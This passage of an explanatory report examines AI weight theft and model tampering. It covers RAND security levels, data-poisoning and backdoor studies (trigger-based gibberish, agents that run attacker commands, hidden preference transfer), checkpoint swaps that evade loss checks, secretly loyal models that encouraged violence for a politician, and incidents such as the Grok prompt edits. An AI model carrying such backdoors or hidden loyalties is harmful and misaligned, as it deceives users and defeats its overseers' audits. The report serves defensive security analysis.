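| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

Each level includes everything below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

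To assign the measures, RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely one operation from each class would be to carry out each attack. Any score above 1 counted as feasible. Each measure then went into the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it defends against. For example, if the experts had scored a wiretap at 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would belong in SL4, and a company aiming for SL3 could leave it out. RAND found eight attacks that only the top two classes could probably carry out. It then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine which measures are in each level.

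Each score is for a single attempt against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack with a 5% chance of working each time has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty independent attempts.

OC3 is an awkward class because it combines criminal gangs with employees. RAND scored each attack by whichever member of the class was best at it, which creates something like a single opponent with an employee's access and a gang's hacking tools. The IAEA warns nuclear regulators against composites of this kind. RAND justifies the grouping by saying that the two threats cost about as much to resist, and it requires both sets of defences because they only partly overlap. This errs on the side of caution, but a company described as "nearly SL3" could be well defended against gangs and poorly defended against its own staff, or the reverse.

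RAND's experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about SL4 and SL5. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously slow down an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND describes what each level should withstand, but it also leaves out a decision that nuclear regulators make, since it doesn't say which level any developer must reach. Someone else could use its scale to set a threat baseline. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on company safety claims, proposes SL3 for current models because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them. It adds that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a careful company shouldn't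 adopt SL5 alone while less careful ones rush ahead.

The scale measures only resistance to theft. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded protecting a model's integrity. It left data poisoning off its list of 38 attacks because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. The narrow scope sensibly kept a large study manageable, and RAND called for more work on integrity. Some of RAND's security measures would still hinder tampering. At SL3, for example, developers regularly compare their systems with a known good configuration, which could expose an altered server but not poisoned training data.

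### How well developers protect their weights now

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, so she has unusually good contacts, but she presented this as a personal estimate and noted that companies don't publish the information. Her remark about laptops suggests that some developers lacked even basic protections, since keeping weights off local devices is an SL2 measure.

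In the same month, Anthropic applied a stricter standard, ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4, using more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic said at the time that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a programme to protect weights against most non-state attackers. It listed ten notable controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and a rule that only pre-approved software can run on staff devices. It said it wasn't yet equipped to stop states using novel attacks or "sophisticated insiders".

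ASL-3 does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition requires no particular skill and covers many of the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insiders.

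Critics also doubt whether Anthropic has met its own standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised a high level of protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this has to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run the data centres that serve Anthropic's models, so their staff may be able to get physically close to the weights. The objection is serious, but it isn't evidence that any cloud staff have tried to steal them.

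*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside essay from around May 2026, gave a more favorable assessment of the industry as a whole, judging leading developers "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It cited Anthropic's published controls as evidence of some progress beyond that level. Approving software in advance is an SL4 measure, and limits on outgoing data come close to one, although Anthropic enforces them in the network and RAND calls for hardware enforcement. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI. It also listed several lapses at Anthropic that spring, including the contractors' access to Mythos Preview and the accidental exposure of source code for its programming tool. None of these lapses is known to have exposed weights, but they make a confident SL3 rating harder to accept.

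RAND is more tentative in its newer study. It says measures at its lower levels match good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing".

These assessments draw on conversations, company statements and lists of controls, not on a published test in which outsiders tried to take a developer's weights. Readers can't tell from a list how well each control works, and the blogger reports that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls in the August 2026 report. It's reasonable to conclude that the best-protected developers are somewhere near SL3 against outside criminals and probably weaker against insiders. The sources agree that leading developers can't yet keep out the most capable states. According to the blogger, Anthropic says this is true of itself and every other leading developer.

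In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It has built prototypes of its main systems to see how much extreme security would slow down work, including on networks cut off from the outside world, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. But in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still says it can't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

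## What does it take to tamper with a model unnoticed?

Isolating a network makes it hard to get weights out, but training data still has to come in. How much access an attacker needs to tamper with a model depends on which part of the process they attack.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | Precision | Must the attacker breach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | The ability to publish text on the web | Low, because the attacker can't tell which pages the developer will keep | No |
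| Private post-training data | An inside job, or a place at a firm that supplies data | High | Usually |
| Data filters | Read access to learn what passes, or write access to change it | None alone, but it makes poisoning more precise | Usually, though some filters are public |
| Training code | Permission to change code that the developer runs | High for slowing training down, lower for planting a behaviour | Usually, unless the code comes from an outside library |
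| Stored checkpoints | Permission to overwrite them, and a poisoned copy | Very high, because the attacker can test the copy first | Yes |
| The deployed model's instructions | Permission to edit the text that the developer puts before each conversation | High, but staff who read the text can see the change | Yes |

### Getting poison into public data

Banerjee and Aarne describe pre-training poisoning as a "spray and pray" operation. The attacker can publish as much text as they like, but can't control whether it gets past the filters or influences the model as intended.

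Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the data for language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training dataset. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

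0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 750. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset would take around 190,000 attempts, which the study considers feasible with automated commenting.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because moderators delete spam and commercial developers may use stricter filters than the open ones. Graf and colleagues also tried web advertisements, but the advertising text never reached the training data because crawlers don't capture it.

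### Why a fixed number of documents matters

Whether one in 750 is good enough depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. With repeats and variations, they trained 72 models.

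Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data worked at every model size, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet they didn't need more poisoned documents. Success was measured by perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

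The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last row below is a hypothetical larger training set.

| Size of training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the attacker had to supply 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | About 6 million |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, an attacker needs no more of them when developers train on more data, and there are more web pages that might carry the poison. A required percentage would give developers some protection as their training data grew, since few attackers could place six million documents.

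The defender's job also gets harder. If staff read 100,000 documents chosen at random from a dataset of a billion, they would have about a one in forty chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why poisoning still works when the poisoned documents are diluted by much more clean data. Another likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently.

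The pattern held in two other experiments. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the second, they taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, using fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

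The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, so they didn't test whether the poison would get past a filter. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they didn't check whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They also didn't test whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne think the results suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They may well be right, but this is an extrapolation, because leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters.

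### What survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, looked at two of these gaps, post-training and more harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

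When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model ran the commands on 92.7% of test prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. The backdoor emerged in the first of three post-training stages, when the model learned to act as an agent, and the other two stages hardly reduced it. Without the trigger, the models almost never misbehaved. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

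These success rates are higher than the chance of the attack working on any particular occasion, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the attack worked at least once. That measure is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents. The largest model still ran the commands on some prompts when the share fell to 0.0005%, or half a million tokens. So pre-training poison can produce a harmful agent, but the experiment isn't evidence that 250 documents would do it reliably.

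Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern with a simple planted bias, which larger models seemed to lose more easily. In the agent experiment, larger models had retained the poisoning better. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then gave them clean post-training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%.

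The trigger probably explains the difference. Ordinary post-training may change a general preference because that preference affects ordinary answers. It has less chance to change a backdoor, which is active only when the trigger appears, because clean training data rarely contains the trigger. But the two teams also used different data, model sizes and measures, so the comparison is tentative.

### Private data and the filters in front of it

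Post-training data gives an attacker more control, and an insider can check what the filters remove before writing the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also vet post-training data less carefully, because they expect attacks to come from the public web. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, so an attacker could infiltrate a contractor instead of the developer, although few people have studied how practical that would be.

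The number of poisoned examples needed is harder to predict in this case. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer someone called Michael in German. When they trained it only on poisoned examples, it almost never learned to do this, even from 100,000 of them. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples, about 500 poisoned ones were enough. But when there were few poisoned examples, adding too much clean data weakened the effect again. Diluting a suspicious dataset may therefore not make it safer, and a fixed number of poisoned examples may not always work for an attacker.

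An attacker with read access to the data filters can learn what gets through and write poisoned data that passes. Outsiders can do this less precisely, since some open datasets come with the filtering tools that produced them. An attacker with write access can change the filters to let the poisoned data through.

If a filter is itself a trained model, the attacker can poison it too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. The classifier otherwise worked well enough that testers might have missed the backdoor. The attack required access to the classifier's training data, which an insider might get more easily than access to the main model.

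Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, such as text meant to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived. A false claim about a company reads like normal prose, so the rewriting model often keeps it.

### Poison with no obvious trace

Most of the poison in these experiments contains the behaviour the attacker wants, so a reviewer who happened to read the right document could see something strange. Two lines of research suggest that reviewers can't always spot poison this way.

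In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday questions. The answers looked harmless and didn't openly mention the attacker's subject, but training on them made the models strongly favorable toward it. The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The attack worked on several unrelated models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though not equally well for every subject.

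The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. They told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and it still caught fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples. They also had another model reword every answer, but GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite in 60% of its replies, down from 80%.

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived all 11 of the defences they tried. That's a fair summary, although one defence completely stopped the Stalin version on one model. That defence was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which a real developer wouldn't have, and it failed against the other three subjects.

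This kind of poisoning also takes much more access than control of a few hundred web pages. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Two thousand out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would have to control a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, so they would probably need to be an insider or a data supplier.

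The experiments covered only likes and dislikes, including a preference that appeared only after a trigger. They didn't cover skills such as writing insecure code. The datasets also trained models to give very short answers, which many developers wouldn't want. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the examples, but didn't formally test this with human reviewers.

Inductive backdoors hide the poison differently. Banerjee and Aarne describe research by Betley and colleagues in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model works out both by generalising. Similarly, someone who notices that a shop was shut on three public holidays may assume that it'll be shut on the fourth, even though none of the facts they learned looks important on its own.

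These backdoors may be easier to catch than Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two datasets from the same research, and the filtering model that was told what to look for found every poisoned example in both. A filter that compared word frequencies caught every poisoned example in one dataset and none in the other. The developer's main difficulty would be knowing what to look for.

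An attacker might also split the poison between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks harmless. The research agenda lists this as a possibility to investigate, not as a demonstrated attack.

### Changing the code, the weights or the instructions

An attacker with access to the training code can slow down training without touching the data. If a hidden bug wastes 10% of the chips' work, a run that should take 100 days takes 111, and staff may well blame the delay on an ordinary mistake. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their study but consider them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. Planting a particular behaviour through the code is harder because the model still has to learn that behaviour from something, so the attacker would probably use the code to bring in poisoned data or weaken a filter.

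Changing the weights directly sounds simpler, but nobody can write a behaviour into them by hand, and crude changes such as random noise raise the model's prediction error. Developers track this error, called the loss, throughout training. For each token of a test text, they take the probability p that the model gave to the correct token and calculate

loss = −ln(p),

and then average the results. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61. If random noise in the weights cuts that to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30. Noise does this to nearly all text at once, so the average jumps. If the attacker sets weights to zero instead, the zeros themselves are visible.

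A backdoor barely affects this average. Suppose one token in a million follows a trigger, and the backdoor adds 10 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average rises by only 0.00001. If the test text doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor may not raise the loss at all.

Swapping in a poisoned checkpoint is therefore the greater worry. The attacker trains the replacement properly, so it predicts ordinary text about as well as the original. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of roughly this kind by fine-tuning existing ones. On ordinary conversations, they measured how much extra loss each altered model would have if the original's predictions were exactly right. The extra loss was below 0.006 in the four main models. They had trained the models to keep this number low, and an attacker could do the same.

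An attacker who swaps in a replacement model can also test it privately first and start again if it fails, whereas someone who poisons web pages gets one try and may wait months for the result. Replacing the finished model rather than an early checkpoint avoids the risk that later training will weaken the backdoor. Any change to the file alters its digital fingerprint, but this reveals the swap only if somebody checks.

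The attacker needs a lot of access. To make a convincing replacement, they need either a copy of the real weights or somewhere inside the company to train the replacement. They also need permission to overwrite the original. An outsider might have to steal the model before tampering with it, so good protection against theft would make tampering harder too. It would do less against an engineer whose job already includes training models and saving checkpoints.

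Attackers can also change the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, instead of the weights. They can write exactly what they want in plain language, but anyone with access can read it, and the next update may delete it. They also have to change the prompt in every service they want to affect. Disguising the instruction as meaningless text would hide it better, but the model would first need training to understand the disguise. Outsiders can plant instructions on web pages that a model reads while it works, but this affects only that session and doesn't alter the model.

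### From backdoors to loyalties

Most of these experiments gave a model one fixed habit, which is far from the fullest kind of secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions that help show the gap: activation breadth (how widely the loyalty activates) and action breadth (how freely the model picks its actions).

| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
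| **Narrow activation** | Inserts one known flaw into code when it sees a password | Looks for the best way to help the principal once it sees a password |
| **Broad activation** | Praises one company whenever companies come up | Watches every conversation for a chance to help the principal |

Researchers have shown that tampering in the top left corner works, with the gibberish backdoor, the switch to German and the agent that runs an attacker's commands. Phantom Transfer comes close to the bottom left because a model can carry its preference into many questions, but the model doesn't plan anything. Tampering in the bottom right corner remains conjecture. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an online post from 2026, uses the same two dimensions and describes the broad kinds, which researchers have explored least, as the most worrying.

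Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. In about 70% of test conversations where a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It almost never did so for another politician. This goes a little beyond a simple backdoor, because the model had to recognise a type of situation rather than a fixed phrase.

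The loyalty took far more data to teach than a simple backdoor. One of the models learned from fewer than 900 examples to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase every time, while the loyalty needed a dataset of about 60,000 conversations. Many of those conversations taught the model when not to act on the loyalty, and a version trained without them supported the wrong politician in 19% of tests. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in new conversations made up by an automated auditor. These results are a first sign that complicated behaviour takes more data to teach, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

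Even this falls far short of a model that schemes. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same point about inductive backdoors. A model can imitate a historical figure, or slightly favour some organisation, without being able to plan on anyone's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that poisoning pre-training data is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty.

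The research agenda argues that the broad kinds should be taken seriously because researchers have already demonstrated many of the pieces. Attackers can poison web data cheaply, hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and preferences can pass through filtered data. But these methods may not work together. For example, Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the training data, while an outsider posting on the web can supply only a tiny one. An insider has fewer of these problems and could combine methods that an outsider can't.

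The agenda proposes building such models in the laboratory to find out which kinds are possible. It also calls for research into which attacks are practical, how well existing defences work, whether safety monitors can be compromised, and whether developers can find and remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. One of its authors acknowledged in the comments that this could also help attackers, and suggested that researchers might publish what they learn from the models without explaining how they made them.

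## Who would steal weights, and who would tamper with a model?

Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from having a copy, while someone who tampers with the model benefits only if other people keep using and trusting it afterward. An executive who can already use the model therefore has little reason to steal it, but could benefit for years from making it secretly loyal to them. A criminal gang might want a copy to sell and not care how the developer's customers use theirs.

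| Attacker | Why steal weights | Why tamper | Access at the start | What might deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | To catch up, or to use the model without safeguards | To slow a rival down, or to plant flaws in software and advice it relies on | Hackers, recruited staff, suppliers | Sanctions and retaliation, if anyone can prove who did it |
| Criminals | To sell the copy, demand a ransom or run scams | To break into companies that use the model | Hacking tools and bought passwords | Prosecution, and easier crimes that pay sooner |
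| Rival firms | To save years of research | To slow a competitor, or have its model recommend their products | New hires, shared suppliers, the public web | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| Aggrieved employees | Revenge, or a head start at a new company | Revenge, or an internal dispute | Their normal working access | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Recruited employees | Money, conviction or pressure | The same | Working access, plus expert help from the recruiter | Prosecution, unless the recruiter can get them out |
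| Executives | Little reason, unless they plan to leave | Private control over a model that others trust | Authority to approve changes and waive checks | Boards, whistleblowers, prosecution |
| Terrorists | Help with weapons | Propaganda, or failures in military systems | Mostly the public web | Retaliation and prosecution, which some would accept |

Banerjee and Aarne rank attackers for tampering only. They think states are the most likely to try, because states have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging important technology. They consider insiders moderately likely to try, since their access makes success easier but legal penalties deter them. They rate terrorists as equally likely to try but less likely to succeed, because small budgets and modest skills push them towards crude poisoning of public data. They leave out criminals who are only after money.

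### When a state would rather tamper than steal

States have sabotaged each other's technology before. Banerjee mentions two attacks on a weapons programme: Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to degrade a rival's AI models until AI is that important to weapons or infrastructure, but they think this could happen soon.

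In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage might come to matter more than theft. A state that is behind can use a stolen model to catch up, but once it has caught up, stealing another is worth much less. Sabotage then becomes more attractive, especially if AI systems are doing much of the research. Progress might be so fast that a setback of weeks or even days would leave the victim permanently behind. This is speculative because it depends on AI research speeding up as sharply as she expects.

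Subversion appeals to attackers because a subverted model can affect every ministry, bank and software company that uses it, whereas a stolen model helps only the thief. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but won't attack any target with a particular marking.

Fear of exposure discourages states from attacking American companies, because a proven attack damages diplomatic relations and may lead to retaliation. States also hesitate to use secret software flaws against less important targets, since a flaw loses its value once the victim finds and fixes it. These concerns do little to protect public training data, because posting poisoned text doesn't use up a secret flaw and investigators may never connect the author to a government.

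### Whether criminals have a reason to tamper

Banerjee and Aarne leave out profit-seeking criminals because they think tampering pays less than stealing weights, ransomware or ordinary data theft, and takes too much technical skill for such a small return. They consider one scheme, in which an attacker biases a model that hedge funds use, buys the shares it will favour and sells them once the price rises. They reject it because the attacker can't predict how traders will use the model's advice, has to time the purchases well and might attract regulators' attention.

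The argument about skill is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis. They describe poisoning public data as relatively easy and expect terrorists with minimal to moderate skills to try it, so a ransomware gang could also post poisoned text.

The argument about money is stronger, but there is a more obvious way to profit from tampering than manipulating shares. A gang could backdoor an agent, as Hu and colleagues did in the laboratory, use it to break into the companies that run it, and then demand ransoms, as gangs already do.

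Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoning campaign costs $200,000, has a 2% chance of working, and earns $100,000 from each company that the gang breaks into. With 500 victims, the expected income is

0.02 × 500 × $100,000 = $1 million,

or five times the cost. But if investigators trace the flaw to the model after 20 victims and the developer withdraws it, the expected income is only $40,000 and the gang loses money. It breaks even at 100 victims.

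Banerjee and Aarne are probably right that most gangs will stick to ransomware, which pays sooner and doesn't depend on someone else's training schedule. That doesn't rule criminals out, because a state could pay a gang to tamper with a model, and the tampering then wouldn't have to make money itself.

A marketing firm could also try a cheaper scheme, closer to spam than to hacking. It could sell the kind of bias towards one company that Graf and colleagues planted, if it could make the bias last. Its clients might include companies that would not risk breaking into a competitor's network.

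### Employees and executives

Banerjee and Aarne put angry employees and employees recruited by foreign actors in one class, but the two would probably behave differently. Someone with a grudge wants the company to feel the damage, and a leak or crude degradation of the model would do that. A recruited employee works for someone who wants nobody to notice and may be willing to wait years for the result.

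Such employees also face a less certain legal threat for tampering than for theft. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested it on employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

Executives matter more for tampering than for theft. They can already use the weights, so a copy adds little unless they plan to start a rival company. But they don't have private control over a model that customers and governments trust, and a secret loyalty to them could provide it. They are also well placed to arrange one. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If changing the training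 data requires a second person's approval, an executive may be the approver or may choose the approver.

Most executives would still need help building the dataset and running the training, and an engineer could refuse or tell someone. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over the engineering, since the executive could then give the order to a model.

It isn't a very reliable protection today either. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for what leaders do when nobody holds them to account. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road, and people inside the company kept this secret for years.

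Junior engineers can be a risk even without an executive's orders, because they work directly on the data and the training systems. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior engineers' actions also attract less attention inside the company than an executive's.

### Thefts on record

The people behind the best-known leaks of model weights probably didn't have to break into the developer. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and about a week later an unidentified person posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

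The best-documented theft at a leading AI developer was of confidential files about computing infrastructure, not weights. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He also told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

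According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google identification card several times to make it seem he was in the office while he was promoting his company in China. The March 2024 indictment says Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, and then found the uploads in its records of his network activity. The earliest were about 19 months old by then.

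A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

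Much about the case remains in dispute. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the files, and that nobody had proved he used them commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Infobae reports that he took about 14,000 pages, while the Department of Justice says more than 2,000. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he acquitted Ding of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

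Banerjee and Aarne's remark about severe legal consequences looks optimistic given this prison sentence. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and the judge had to exceed it to impose nearly a year. Prosecutors also failed to prove espionage, even though the man had applied to a Chinese government talent programme. Linking a foreign state to a few hundred anonymous web pages would be much harder.

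Two other incidents exposed information about models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes a reported theft of product secrets through OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI had not confirmed the theft in detail at the time. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public through a wrong setting in its content management system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts that described the unreleased Claude Mythos. Neither account mentions any loss of weights.

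### Tampering on record

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt an internal model-training project. It dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

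The story became public in October 2024, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged ByteDance's large language model, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. ByteDance says the interference affected only a research project, not any official ones. These are one side's claims, and the press reports predate any judgment. Tian was clearly a capable researcher. While ByteDance was suing him, a paper on which he was first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to Yicai's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*.

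If the allegation is true, an insider with a grudge tampered with a training project by changing its code. But one case doesn't overturn Banerjee and Aarne's ranking, and an angry intern is probably much easier to catch than an intelligence service.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said somebody had got round its review process, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. It didn't name anyone in either case, so outsiders have only the company's word that nobody senior approved the changes. The weights stayed the same, and users noticed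 quickly because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations.

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, citing an account that Pliny co-wrote. That claim needs more caution. In his earlier post, Banerjee described a similar backdoor in Grok 4, which dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". The model had trained on posts from X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, which are prompts for getting round safeguards. Banerjee called this unintentional and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories.

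Banerjee may have seen new evidence about R1 later, but the claim still needs independent confirmation. A convincing test would be to find the planted text in R1's training data and train a comparable model without it, which probably only DeepSeek could do.

The evidence for poisoning by a state is weaker still. Russia's Pravda network, roughly 150 websites, has published millions of articles in a form that suits the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model. In a preliminary study he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites were almost all in answers on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, which suggests the chatbots found the articles through web searches.

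None of this shows how common tampering is. People noticed Grok's strange answers, but ordinary users would not notice a backdoor that works as intended, and a developer that finds one has reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee makes the same point about sabotage between states, where the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. The short public record is therefore compatible with many successful attacks or with none. Some thefts must be missing from it too, although a stolen model may turn up later when somebody sells or publishes it.

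### How one attack can prepare the other

A capable attacker could use theft to prepare for tampering. Thiergart warned that stolen technical secrets allow better-informed sabotage. Stolen weights would also help by giving the attacker a private copy for preparing a model swap.

Weight theft would also enable an unusual kind of poisoning known as subliminal learning. Banerjee describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers contained nothing about owls. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, so an outsider trying to influence a closed model this way would first need a copy of it or of another model built on the same base. They would then have to get the numbers into the developer's training data before the developer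 moved to a new base model.

Tampering can also enable theft. An engineer who can change the code that serves a model might add hidden code that copies the weights, or raise the limit on outgoing data. An attacker might instead backdoor the coding model that the developer's staff use, so that it writes a security flaw into the company's systems that the attacker later uses to steal the weights.

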